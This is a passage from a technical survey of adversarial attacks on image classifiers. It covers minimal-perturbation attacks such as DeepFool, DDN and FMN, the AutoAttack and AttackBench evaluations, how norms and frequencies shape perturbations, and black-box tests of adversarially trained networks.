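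The perturbations also came closer to meeting the condition. Their average cosine similarity with the gradient rose from 0.14 to 0.72 on ResNet-18 and from 0.21 to 0.80 on WRN-28-10. On LeNet, where DeepFool's average was already 0.89, it rose to 0.92.

However, a parallel perturbation isn't always minimal. From the point (1, 0) inside the ellipse, the boundary point (2, 0) satisfies the condition at a distance of 1, but other boundary points are only 0.82 away. The method can also fail where the boundary curves strongly. From (3, 1), the projection moves DeepFool's result to (1.87, 0.81), and the next DeepFool run ends at (1.70, 0.53), on the other side of the nearest point. The distance rises from 1.36 to 1.38 because the boundary's radius of curvature near the nearest point is only about 0.7. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues rely on earlier findings that the boundaries of modern networks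 curve little near real images.

### DDN and attacks that adapt a radius or penalty

DDN, short for decoupled direction and norm, doesn't use the linearised boundary to set its step length. Rony and colleagues place each new point at a chosen distance ε_k from the original, then enlarge or shrink that distance depending on the label. For an untargeted attack, with J the cross-entropy loss and a the step size, the update is:

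g = ∇J(x_{k−1}, y)

ε_k = (1 − γ)·ε_{k−1} if x_{k−1} is mislabelled, otherwise (1 + γ)·ε_{k−1}

δ_k = x_{k−1} − x + a·g/‖g‖₂

x_k = clip( x + ε_k·δ_k/‖δ_k‖₂ )

DDN returns the closest adversarial example it has found. The radius starts at 1 with γ = 0.05, and the step size a falls from 1 to 0.01 during the run. Suppose the search has found the best direction and the boundary lies at a distance of 1.30. The radius grows to 1.340 in six steps and crosses the boundary. It then alternates between the two sides, taking the values 1.273, 1.337, 1.270, 1.333 and so on. Each pair of steps shortens the radius by 0.25%, so the search becomes finer without a separate binary search.

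Unlike Carlini and Wagner's attack, DDN has no penalty weight to search for. DDN also divides g by its length, so it takes useful steps even when the gradient is tiny. After 100 steps, its mean perturbation was 4% longer than Carlini and Wagner's on MNIST, 3% shorter on CIFAR-10 and 18% shorter on Inception v3. DDN attacked 1,000 ImageNet images in less than ten minutes, while Carlini and Wagner's attack took more than 35 hours.

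FMN, introduced by Pintor and colleagues in 2021, extends DDN's adaptive radius to the ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. ALMA returns to a penalty but adjusts its weight during a single run, using an augmented Lagrangian, a standard method for constrained problems. PDPGD also updates the perturbation and the penalty weight together, and handles the norm in a separate "proximal" step. σ-zero is an ℓ0 attack. The number of changed values has no useful gradient, so σ-zero minimises a smooth approximation of it and resets very small changes to zero.

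Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared several of these attacks on ordinary networks. The table gives the median ℓ2 length, with the number of gradients per image in brackets.

| Attack | WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 (14) | 0.31 (23) |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 (25) | 0.09 (37) |
| ALMA | 0.10 (100) | 0.10 (100) |
| FAB | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (900) |
| FMN | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (1,000) |
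| DDN | 0.13 (100) | 0.17 (1,000) |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.12 (90,000) | 0.21 (82,667) |

SuperDeepFool's perturbations were about a third as long as DeepFool's, and it used less than twice as many gradients. Its perturbations were only 0.01 shorter than ALMA's, the smallest difference these rounded figures can show, so its clearer advantage over the newer attacks is speed. On an MNIST network trained for provable robustness, ALMA found shorter perturbations than SuperDeepFool (a median of 1.26, compared with 1.37) but used 1,000 gradients, while SuperDeepFool used 52.

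### AutoAttack

For tests at a fixed budget, the standard tool is AutoAttack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, wanted a test that needs no tuning for each new defence. It runs four attacks and counts an image as fooled if any of them succeeds:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
- APGD on a loss called DLR, for 100 steps toward each of nine wrong classes.
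- FAB, for 100 steps toward each of the same nine classes.
- Square Attack, a score-based attack that uses random search and no gradients, for 5,000 queries.

APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size as it runs. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at preset steps (22, 41, 57 and so on in a 100-step run). It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving, it continues from the best point found so far.

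The DLR loss removes the dependence on the scale of the scores:

DLR = −( z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i ) / ( z_(1) − z_(3) )

where z_y is the correct class's score, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 10, 8 and 5 and the first class is correct, the loss is −2/5, and it stays the same if every score is multiplied by 100.

FAB is the only attack in AutoAttack that looks for the smallest perturbation, and it succeeds if the perturbation it finds is within the budget. AutoAttack uses a targeted version because the original needs a gradient for every class at every step, which takes too much computation with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The targeted version considers only the boundary between the correct class and one chosen class, but any wrong label counts as a success.

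FAB alone gave the lowest accuracy on only five of 46 defended networks, while APGD with DLR was usually the strongest attack in the ensemble on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. FAB still strengthens the ensemble because the attacks succeed on different images. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 33.6% under APGD with DLR, 31.2% under FAB, and 29.4% under the full ensemble.

FAB's resistance to gradient masking has limits. Xiao and colleagues designed a CIFAR-10 network that obscures its gradients, and FAB failed on every image the network had labelled correctly, leaving accuracy at 79.3%. Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%. FAB is also poorly suited to classifiers with a random component, because the adversarial images it finds lie so close to the decision boundary that a small variation can restore the correct label.

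Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks. The measured robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one network, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues later replaced AutoAttack's targeted APGD attack with SuperDeepFool. On six adversarially trained networks, this reduced gradient computations by 23% to 65%, and the measured robust accuracy was the same or lower on five.

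### AttackBench

Researchers who introduce an attack usually choose the settings for comparing it with older ones. The May 2025 version of *AttackBench* tests 102 implementations of known attacks, taken from six software libraries and the original code, under the same conditions. The tests use the whole CIFAR-10 test set with five networks and 5,000 ImageNet images with four. Most of the networks have a defence.

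Each attack may use at most 2,000 queries per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. After that, the benchmark returns a correct prediction and a zero gradient, so the search cannot progress further. The benchmark records the closest adversarial example found, even if the attack's own code would have returned a later, worse one. Fixed-budget attacks such as APGD must search for the smallest ε at which they succeed, and the queries for this search count toward the limit.

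To score the attacks, the benchmark first takes the shortest perturbation that any of them found for each image. These distances form the best known robustness curve. Let ε₀ be the distance at which that curve reaches zero. The optimality of an attack on one network is then

optimality = (clean accuracy × ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (clean accuracy × ε₀ − area under the best known curve)

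with both areas measured from 0 to ε₀. An attack that matches the best known distance on every image scores 100%, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0%.

Suppose the best known distances for five images are 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.4. Clean accuracy is 80% and ε₀ is 1.4, so their product is 1.12. The area under the best curve equals the average distance, 0.64. If an attack finds distances of 0, 0.4, 0.7, 1.2 and 2.0, the last one counts as 1.4 and the area is 0.74. The attack's optimality is (1.12 − 0.74)/(1.12 − 0.64), or 79%. A score of 100% doesn't prove that the perturbations are minimal, because the best known curve comes from the tested attacks.

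The overall score is the average over the networks. The table shows the three best attacks for each norm, using the best implementation of each.

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 98.4%, FMN 85.3%, VFGA 80.2% | σ-zero 99.8%, FMN 87.5%, VFGA 71.2% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD 93.2%, APGD 90.9%, FMN 90.4% | APGD 98.0%, PDPGD 97.3%, targeted APGD 94.8% |
| ℓ2 | DDN 92.9%, APGD 92.9%, targeted APGD 92.2% | DDN 98.6%, targeted APGD 98.1%, BIM 97.3% |
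| ℓ∞ | targeted APGD 97.6%, APGD 97.5%, BIM 94.6% | targeted APGD 99.2%, PDPGD 98.2%, FMN 98.2% |

VFGA is a fast ℓ0 attack, and BIM is an early iterated form of FGSM. ℓ0 is the only norm in which one attack clearly leads. APGD and BIM do well, which shows that a fixed-budget attack inside a search over ε can match attacks designed to find the minimum. Nearly all the top attacks normalise the gradient or project it linearly, so its size doesn't determine the length of the step. None of the attacks that ranked first uses a fixed step size.

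DDN's first place in ℓ2 on ImageNet conflicts with the comparison by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, where DDN's median perturbation on a ResNet-50 was 70% longer than FMN's. On the undefended ResNet-50 in *AttackBench*, DDN scored 99.4% and FMN 97.1%. The benchmark didn't include SuperDeepFool, so the evidence for that attack's lead comes only from tests in its own paper.

DeepFool was among the five lowest-ranked attacks on CIFAR-10 in both norms it supports. Foolbox's version scored 40.6% in ℓ2 and 46.8% in ℓ∞, and the ART library's version scored 32.3% in ℓ2. DeepFool stops when the label changes, so it leaves most of its 2,000 queries unused. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, Foolbox's version used about 160 queries per image and scored 67.2% in ℓ2, while DDN used about 2,000 and scored 98.0%.

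FAB missed the top five mainly because of one network, which uses the defence by Xiao and colleagues that FAB had also failed against in AutoAttack. FAB and DeepFool each scored about 1% on this network in ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Both changed the label of more than 90% of the images, but only with very large perturbations. DDN scored 83.2% on it in ℓ2, probably because it uses the gradient's direction but not its size. Without this network, FAB's ℓ∞ average would be 97.8%, close to targeted APGD's 98.3%.

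Differences between implementations of the same attack were sometimes larger than those between attacks. In ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% with its original code but 26% in ART, where five restarts used up the query limit before the search could reach smaller budgets. In ℓ2 on ImageNet, APGD scored 36.2% with its original code, which used the cross-entropy loss, and 95.9% in the library AdvLib, which used the DLR loss. Some versions of FAB and of Carlini and Wagner's attack compute the gradients of two scores separately, which takes two backward passes instead of one.

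*AttackBench* reports five programming errors and describes three. The original code for the Brendel–Bethge attack crashes unless it finds a misclassified starting point for every image. DeepFool in the Torchattacks library fails on a batch if an image's label equals the number of classes. Foolbox's ℓ0 version of FMN can crash during its projection step.

Foolbox's version of the Brendel–Bethge attack also ranked among the worst, although Brendel and colleagues had found the attack at least as strong as its rivals. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network in ℓ2, this version used 634 forward passes per image and no backward passes. Its success rate of 5.4% was almost the same as the share of images the network already misclassified. The attack therefore seems to have stalled while looking for starting points, so its low score is weak evidence about the method itself.

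## What the perturbations of each attack look like (2016 onward)

Benchmarks rank minimal-perturbation attacks by the length of their perturbations, but perturbations of the same length can look very different. They may change a few pixels strongly or every pixel slightly, and they may vary gradually across the image or alternate from pixel to pixel. These differences depend on the norm, the attack's search method, and the network under attack.

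### How the norm shapes a perturbation

Suppose an image has four values and the correct class leads by 0.9. The lead is linear with gradient (4, 2, 2, 1), so lowering the first value by 0.1 cuts the lead by 0.4. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give a general ℓp form of the DeepFool step, which changes each value in proportion to |w|^(q−1), where w is that value's gradient entry and q = p/(p−1). The table shows the smallest perturbation in each norm that brings the lead to zero.

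| Norm | Reduction of each value | ℓ1 size | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size | Hoyer measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.100, 0.100, 0.100, 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0 |
| ℓ2 | 0.144, 0.072, 0.072, 0.036 | 0.324 | 0.180 | 0.144 | 0.20 |
| ℓ1.5 | 0.178, 0.044, 0.044, 0.011 | 0.278 | 0.189 | 0.178 | 0.53 |
| ℓ1 | 0.225, 0, 0, 0 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 1 |

In ℓ∞ only the largest change counts, so the attack changes every value by that amount. In ℓ2 the changes are proportional to the gradient. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes, so the attack puts all of the change into the value with the steepest gradient. If that value reaches black or white and more change is needed, the attack moves on to the next steepest. The Hoyer measure calculates a perturbation's sparsity from the ratio of its ℓ1 norm to its ℓ2 norm. It is 0 if all values change equally and 1 if only one changes.

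Measurements on CIFAR-10 agree with the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 rows. Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (*Not So Robust after All*, 2024) attacked three ResNet-50 networks with PGD and divided the ℓ2 length of each successful perturbation by its largest change to any single value. This ratio is 1 if only one value changes and √3072, or about 55.4, if all 3072 values change equally. The table gives the smallest and largest ratio for each network.

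| Network | ℓ∞ attack, budget 0.03 | ℓ2 attack, budget 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.6 to 55.4 | 4.6 to 14.4 |
| Trained on ℓ2 PGD examples | 45.8 to 55.4 | 3.3 to 14.3 |
| Trained on ℓ∞ PGD examples | 45.4 to 55.4 | 1.6 to 7.3 |

The ℓ∞ attack changes nearly every value by the full budget. Gaussian noise of the same dimension has a ratio of about 15, so the ℓ2 perturbations are more uneven than noise. They are most uneven on the ℓ∞-trained network, probably because its training protects it against many small changes but not against a few large ones. But the ℓ2 attack fooled that network on only 10% of images, so the images in the last row are an unusual group.

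### What each search leaves behind

DeepFool's ℓ2 perturbation is usually the sum of fewer than three gradient steps, so it should resemble the network's gradient near the image. Carlini and Wagner's attack also follows gradients but takes many more steps. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez et al., 2020) reports that such attacks generally find perturbations very similar to DeepFool's. This similarity can't hold for every network, because on WRN-28-10 DeepFool's perturbations were two to four times as long as those of other attacks.

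The perturbation from a label-only walk has a second component, which comes from the perturbation the walk started with. An untargeted Boundary Attack starts from uniform noise, which is typically at an ℓ2 distance of at least 112 from a 224-by-224 colour image. On ResNet-50, the median distance at the end of the attack was about 0.12, roughly a thousandth of the starting distance.

If the boundary is flat and the shortest perturbation has length m, a perturbation of length D that ends on the boundary consists of the shortest one plus sideways noise that the attack has not yet removed. This noise makes up 1 − (m/D)² of the squared length. At seven times the minimum length, which is about what HopSkipJump had reached on ResNet-50 after 20,000 queries, the noise makes up 98% of the squared length. The share is 75% at twice the minimum and 17% at 1.1 times the minimum.

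Ten runs that Brendel and colleagues made on one image support this for walks that run to convergence. The difference images show only two patterns, whereas all ten would differ if the starting noise still dominated.

A targeted walk starts from another photograph, so the perturbation that remains should contain traces of that photograph instead of noise. This is only an inference from the algorithm. In the run from a Dalmatian to a tiger cat, people soon could not see the dog, but the perturbation could still contain a faint trace of it.

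When an attack saves queries by restricting its search, the restriction is visible in the perturbation. In examples from Brunner and colleagues, perturbations made with ordinary Gaussian noise are grainy, while those made with Perlin noise, a texture used in computer graphics, vary smoothly. Their mask concentrates the change on the central object when the original and starting images have similar backgrounds. In one targeted attack on a picture of a bell, the plain Boundary Attack's perturbation had a length of 18.52 after 15,000 queries, or about 9 levels per value on the 256-level scale. With smooth noise, the mask and a surrogate's gradient, the length was 4.78, or about 2 levels per value.

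The surrogate's gradient should add the surrogate's own texture, but this too is an inference. The nearest measurement concerns transfer attacks, which rely on a surrogate alone. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes one that searches the compressed space of an image generator. The paper reports that this attack's perturbations have most of their energy in gradual changes, while those from transfer attacks that work directly on pixels spread theirs over finer detail. It attributes the difference to the generator's decoder, so the search space shaped the pattern in this case.

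Several groups have trained classifiers to recognise which attack produced a perturbation. *Adversarial Attack Attribution* (2021) reports that DeepFool and FGSM perturbations are easy to tell apart on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Size alone might be enough to distinguish them, but in *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples* (2021), Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues found that attacks leave different signatures even under the same constraints. For *PRAT* (2023), Ambati, Akhtar and colleagues collected more than 180,000 perturbed ImageNet images from 13 attacks, including DeepFool, Carlini and Wagner's attack and the Boundary Attack, and trained a network to extract an approximate signature from the altered image.

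Identifying the attack is much harder without the original image. In a test with 17 combinations of attack and budget, *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples* (2023) reports an average accuracy of only 55% from the altered images, with large variation between training runs. Classifiers given the true perturbations did much better.

### Sparsity and smoothness between ℓ1 and ℓ2

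Most attacks use an ℓp norm with p = 1, 2 or ∞. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026), Duhme, Eilers and Jiang varied p from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05. They attacked nine networks on four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, flowers and traffic signs. For each norm, network and dataset, they chose the perturbation budget that reduced accuracy to a third of its clean value, so that all the attacks were equally effective.

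They measured sparsity with the Hoyer measure and the Gini index. A perturbation can score as sparse on both if most of the change is in a few pixels, even if many others change by tiny amounts. They measured smoothness by how much a perturbation changes when blurred, how much it changes when a filter removes fine detail, and how well each pixel's value can be predicted from the slope at its neighbours.

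Smoothness rose with p and levelled off at about p = 1.4. Sparsity peaked near p = 1.3 and fell fastest between 1.4 and 1.8. The best compromise was therefore a p between 1.3 and 1.5, close to 1.3 for convolutional networks and usually higher for transformers.

The linear example predicts that sparsity keeps rising as p falls to 1. Duhme and colleagues attribute the peak at p = 1.3 mainly to a change of algorithm, since they used ℓ1-APGD at p = 1 and another attack, AFW, for every larger p. Their paper is inconsistent about which attack's perturbations are sparser on the Hoyer and Gini measures, though ℓ1-APGD changed more pixels on most models. Changing the algorithm at p = 1 also can't explain a peak within the range where they used only AFW. AFW may search less well as p approaches 1, where it becomes numerically unstable.

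A simpler possible cause of the rise in smoothness is that the perturbations get smaller. As defined, the three smoothness measures are not divided by the perturbation's size, so doubling a perturbation makes it count as less smooth. In the linear example, the ℓ2 size falls from 0.225 to 0.180 as p goes from 1 to 2, which would raise the smoothness score even if the pattern stayed the same.

Duhme and colleagues also trained the networks on adversarial examples with p drawn at random between 1 and 2. Attacks on the trained networks with p near 1 had to change almost every pixel, so this training was especially effective against sparse perturbations. They rescaled each smoothness curve separately to run from 0 to 1, so the curves can't show whether perturbations of the trained networks are smoother.

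### How concentrated an ℓ1 perturbation has to be

An ℓ1 attack tends to make a few large changes, but it may also succeed without them. In the linear example, capping the change to each value at 0.15 forces the attack to change two values by 0.15 instead of one by 0.225. This raises the ℓ1 size from 0.225 to 0.30, and the attack still succeeds if its budget is at least 0.30.

In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested this on real networks. They ran three attacks with an ℓ1 budget of 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 on ImageNet, and limited how much each value could change, using caps from 2/255 to 64/255. For each attack and network, they chose the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success rate.

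In all 18 settings with ordinary networks, that cap was 32/255 or lower. The median attack kept 97% of its success while its largest change fell by 80%. The 97% partly results from the selection rule, so the low caps are more informative.

A tighter cap might also make an attack use less of its budget, which alone would reduce the largest change. Shirian and colleagues therefore compared capped and uncapped perturbations with nearly the same ℓ1 size. They measured each perturbation's spread by its effective support, ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂², which equals the number of changed values when all the changes are the same size. The table gives medians for APGD.

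| Network | Cap | Largest change, uncapped / capped | Effective support, uncapped / capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 0.306 / 0.063 | 37 / 90 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4/255 | 0.457 / 0.016 | 215 / 1,770 |

The attack has to enforce the cap during its search. On CIFAR-10, clipping finished APGD perturbations to 16/255 gave a success rate of 47%, compared with 92% when the search enforced the cap. For FMN, the rates were 4% and 92%.

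The uncapped baselines were not optimal. On an ImageNet vision transformer, APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255, even though the uncapped attack was free to use any perturbation allowed under the cap. The concentrated perturbations in these tests therefore result partly from how the attacks search.

Among the adversarially trained networks, APGD tolerated a cap of 32/255 on one trained against ℓ1 attacks, but needed the full range to keep 95% of its success on two transformers trained against ℓ∞ attacks. The transformer results fit the uneven ℓ2 perturbations that Garaev and colleagues found on their ℓ∞-trained network. But another ℓ1 attack, SLIDE, tolerated a cap of 4/255 on the ImageNet transformer, so how concentrated the perturbation must be also depends on the attack.

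### Spatial frequency

A Fourier transform splits an image into waves, from gradual changes at low frequencies to fine alternations between neighbouring pixels at high ones. Brunner and colleagues wrote in 2018 that most attacks produce high-frequency perturbations. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) called this a common myth, because FGSM's perturbations lay at the frequencies the network was most sensitive to, which were not always high.

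Later measurements support the second view. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) reports that the spectrum of a perturbation closely resembles the network's own sensitivity to each frequency, which varies with the dataset, architecture and training method. This is expected, since attacks such as PGD follow the gradient. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) similarly concludes that white-box attacks adapt to the frequencies a model uses. The same should hold for DeepFool, which also uses gradients. The noise left over in an unfinished label-only walk should instead spread evenly over all frequencies, whatever the network.

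Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, removed the high frequencies from attacked CIFAR-10 images and gradually restored them. The accuracy of ordinary convolutional networks first rose to around 40%, as the images became sharper, then fell to zero as the perturbation's high-frequency part returned. Vision transformers were already vulnerable at low and middle frequencies. The pattern was similar for FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack and Carlini and Wagner's attack, so it depended more on the network than on which of these attacks was used.

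The low and middle frequencies of the perturbations accounted for most of their effect on adversarially trained networks. These perturbations had less high-frequency content than perturbations against ordinary networks, but the attacked images still had more of it than natural images do. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that an ordinary vision transformer on ImageNet depended less on high frequencies than an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, but more on middle frequencies than an adversarially trained transformer. Adversarial training therefore makes perturbations smoother on both datasets, but the change is easier to see on CIFAR-10.

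### The distance to the boundary at each frequency

To measure this effect, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues restricted DeepFool to one narrow frequency band at a time and recorded how large a perturbation it needed to change the label. This gave the distance to the decision boundary in each band. On ordinary MNIST and ImageNet networks, the boundary was much closer at low frequencies than at high ones. On CIFAR-10, the distances were more even.

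The training data determine much of this pattern. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped low and high frequencies in every training image, the distances on MNIST and ImageNet largely swapped too. When they removed the high frequencies from CIFAR-10, a network trained on the filtered images became almost insensitive to those frequencies and lost only about 3 percentage points of accuracy on the original images. A network trained on the original images classified 27% of the filtered ones correctly, so it relied on fine detail that people barely notice.

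For a linear lead, the distances in separate bands determine the shortest perturbation. If m_i is the distance within band i and m the overall distance, then

1/m² = Σ 1/m_i²

and band i holds a share (m/m_i)² of the perturbation's squared length. Suppose there are two bands, low and high, each with a distance of 1. The overall distance is 0.71, and each band holds half of the squared length. If training raises the distances to 2 and 10, the overall distance becomes 1.96 and the high band's share falls to 4%. The perturbation is then both longer and smoother.

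After adversarial training on ℓ2 PGD examples, distances to the decision boundary grew in every frequency band. On all three datasets they grew most at high frequencies, even though the perturbations used during training on CIFAR-10 had hardly any high-frequency content. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues explain that small shifts of the training images can hide some features from the network, which then stops using them. In a synthetic example, slightly enlarging one feature made a network stop using another completely. They also fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network on DeepFool-perturbed versions of 100 training images. The boundary moved far from those images in the attacked directions but changed much less around others.

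The formula may also resolve an apparent conflict about ImageNet. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* reports that ordinary ImageNet networks are most sensitive to middle and high frequencies, whereas Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found the shortest distances at low frequencies. If one low band has a distance of 1 and 99 higher bands each have a distance of 5, the low band is the most sensitive, but the higher bands together account for 80% of the perturbation's squared length.

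### Perturbations that resemble the new class

The gradient of an ordinary network usually looks like noise, but in an adversarially trained network it often follows the outlines of objects. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) shows that in face recognition, the gradients of adversarially trained models trace the eyes, nose, mouth and contours of the face. The paper credits Tsipras, Kaur and their colleagues with early evidence for such gradients in 2019. It also cites a 2023 result by Ganz and colleagues that training a network to have aligned gradients can make it more robust.

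*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) draws on the same literature to explain why robust networks respond less to fine detail that people ignore. An attacker therefore has fewer directions that change the scores without changing what a person sees.

An ordinary network's gradient can also misrepresent what the network uses. According to *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), Srinivas and Fleuret showed in 2021 that one can alter these gradients arbitrarily without affecting the network's loss or accuracy. For example, adding the same function of the input to every class's score changes each score's gradient but none of the probabilities. This doesn't affect DeepFool's perturbations, because DeepFool uses differences between gradients, and the added function cancels in those differences.

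*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* uses a robust classifier to guide an image generator toward a chosen class, and the changes are expected to show recognisable features of that class. A minimal perturbation of the same classifier should have similar features, because it is parallel to the difference between two gradients at the nearest boundary point. However, most of this evidence comes from pictures of gradients and from large changes to images, and the features of a minimal perturbation may be too faint to recognise without amplification.

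*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the main directions of variation in natural images with those in the set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. Even for the most robust networks, the overlap was only slightly greater than chance. This is compatible with gradients that follow an object's outline near a photograph, since the network can still confidently classify vast numbers of meaningless images elsewhere. But it counts against the idea that a robust network sees images as people do.

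### Whether people can see a small perturbation

The norm of a perturbation does not reliably indicate how visible it is. The usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is small, but it is enough to change one colour channel of one pixel by half its range. Garaev and colleagues treat an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 as both indistinguishable to the eye, although their ℓ∞ perturbations were five to seven times as large in ℓ2 norm.

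Some researchers therefore use distances that neural networks compute from image features, such as LPIPS and DISTS. When Shirian and colleagues capped APGD at 4/255 on ImageNet, the median LPIPS distance fell by 68% and the median DISTS distance by 62%. They point out that this does not prove people would notice the change less. *Latent Transfer Attack* includes a user study to measure what people notice, and plots how often each attack goes unnoticed separately from how often it fools the target.

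The shortest ℓ2 perturbations for ordinary ImageNet networks are unlikely to change what a person sees, because they average less than a tenth of a level per value. This is harder to judge for adversarially trained networks, which require larger perturbations. For the two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks that Rony and colleagues tested, the average was about 3 to 4 levels per value, five to seven times as large as for an ordinary network. If a perturbation is large enough and also resembles the new class, it may change what a person sees, and the result is then no longer an adversarial example.

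## Black-box and hybrid attacks against adversarially trained models (2018 onward)

Adversarial training uses gradients to make its training examples, so it might protect only against attackers who also use gradients. If training moves the decision boundary beyond the perturbation budget, no attacker can succeed within that budget, whatever they know about the model. Failed white-box attacks don't prove that training has done this, because attacks without gradients can find adversarial examples that white-box attacks miss.

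### Early tests on defended models

Chen and colleagues ran HopSkipJump, which needs only a model's predicted labels, against the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. With 50,000 queries per image and ℓ∞ perturbations of at most 0.3, it succeeded on 11.0% of images, reducing the network's accuracy to 87.6%. BIM, the iterated form of FGSM, succeeded on only 7.4% even though it used the network's gradients.

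Two other defences did much worse. On a distilled network, HopSkipJump succeeded on 86% of images within the same budget after 1,000 queries, and on 99% after 50,000. Region-based classification labels many random points in a small cube around the image and takes a majority vote. HopSkipJump fooled it on 82% of images with 2,000 queries, but Chen and colleagues had to make the binary search for the boundary coarser because the random votes disturbed it.

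In 2020, Dong, Fu and colleagues compared 15 attacks on 16 models in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*. They allowed score-based attacks up to 20,000 queries per image. Of these attacks, NES estimates the gradient from the scores of random nearby images, while NATTACK looks for a Gaussian distribution around the image whose samples are likely to be adversarial. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

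| Attack | Ordinary | PGD-trained | TRADES | JPEG | ADP | RSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 87.3% | 84.9% | 80.9% | 94.1% | 86.1% |
| BIM, white-box | 0.0% | 48.3% | 56.8% | 3.2% | 12.2% | 23.5% |
| DeepFool, white-box | 0.0% | 56.5% | 60.6% | 3.1% | 28.7% | 35.9% |
| BIM through a surrogate | 70.3% | 70.2% | 72.2% | 58.9% | 71.4% | 60.0% |
| NES, score-based | 0.0% | 65.5% | 66.7% | 2.1% | 12.1% | 79.7% |
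| NATTACK, score-based | 0.0% | 48.6% | 55.8% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 48.6% |

The JPEG defence compresses each image before classifying it. ADP trains several networks to make different mistakes, and RSE adds random noise inside a network and averages the results.

On the two adversarially trained networks, the best gradient-free attack did about as well as the best gradient-based one. Adversarial training increased the median ℓ∞ distance about 15-fold, from 0.002 on the ordinary network to 0.030 on the PGD-trained one, under both BIM, which uses gradients, and NATTACK, which does not.

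Transfer attacks were much weaker. Dong and colleagues used the TRADES network as the surrogate for every other model and the PGD-trained network as the surrogate for TRADES, because examples made on other models rarely fooled these two. But the TRADES surrogate worked poorly against the ordinary network, which kept 70.3% accuracy.

Deep Defense, which adds the length of DeepFool's perturbation to the training loss, had zero accuracy at this budget under BIM, NES or NATTACK. However, the benchmark may have tested the undefended network, because the clean accuracy was 79.7%, the figure Yan and colleagues reported before fine-tuning.

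### Label-only attacks as a test for gradient masking

If a gradient attack does worse than a label-only attack, gradient masking is one possible reason.

Suppose an image is a single number, and a defence rounds it to the nearest multiple of 0.25 before classifying it. The label changes when the rounded value reaches 0.5, which happens for inputs of 0.375 or more. The rounded value is constant between jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and PGD starting from an original image at 0.1 never moves. A label-only attack can instead start from 1, where the label is wrong, and repeatedly halve the interval between 0.1 and 1. Ten queries locate the boundary to within 0.001.

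The JPEG and ADP columns show the same pattern for attacks that use scores instead of labels. On ADP, accuracy was 12.2% under BIM and 2.4% under NATTACK, so BIM overstated the model's robustness by about ten percentage points. Dong and colleagues had approximated the missing or unreliable gradients for defences with non-differentiable or random steps, but the score-based attacks were still more effective on JPEG.

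*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes a defence that distorts a model's scores to misdirect score-based attacks without reducing its accuracy on clean images. The distortion does not affect attacks that use only labels, as long as the labels stay the same.

A gradient attack can also lose because it searches badly. NATTACK beat DeepFool on the PGD-trained network, 48.6% to 56.5%, but so did BIM, so the network's gradients were usable. HopSkipJump's win over BIM on MNIST has a similar explanation. In the tests of FAB, PGD with 100 random starts reduced the MNIST network's accuracy to 87.6%, the same level HopSkipJump reached with 50,000 queries. When a label-only attack wins, a tester should first strengthen the gradient attack, and suspect masking if the gap remains.

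A label-only attack doing worse than a white-box attack is only weak evidence against gradient masking. RSE kept 79.7% accuracy under NES but 23.5% under BIM, because its random outputs disrupt gradient estimates made from queries. An attack can also fail because it ignores how the system resizes or compresses images. According to Djilani and colleagues, an earlier study found that such preprocessing made label-only attacks seven times less effective until the attacker accounted for it.

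### Thirteen attacks on two ResNet-50 networks

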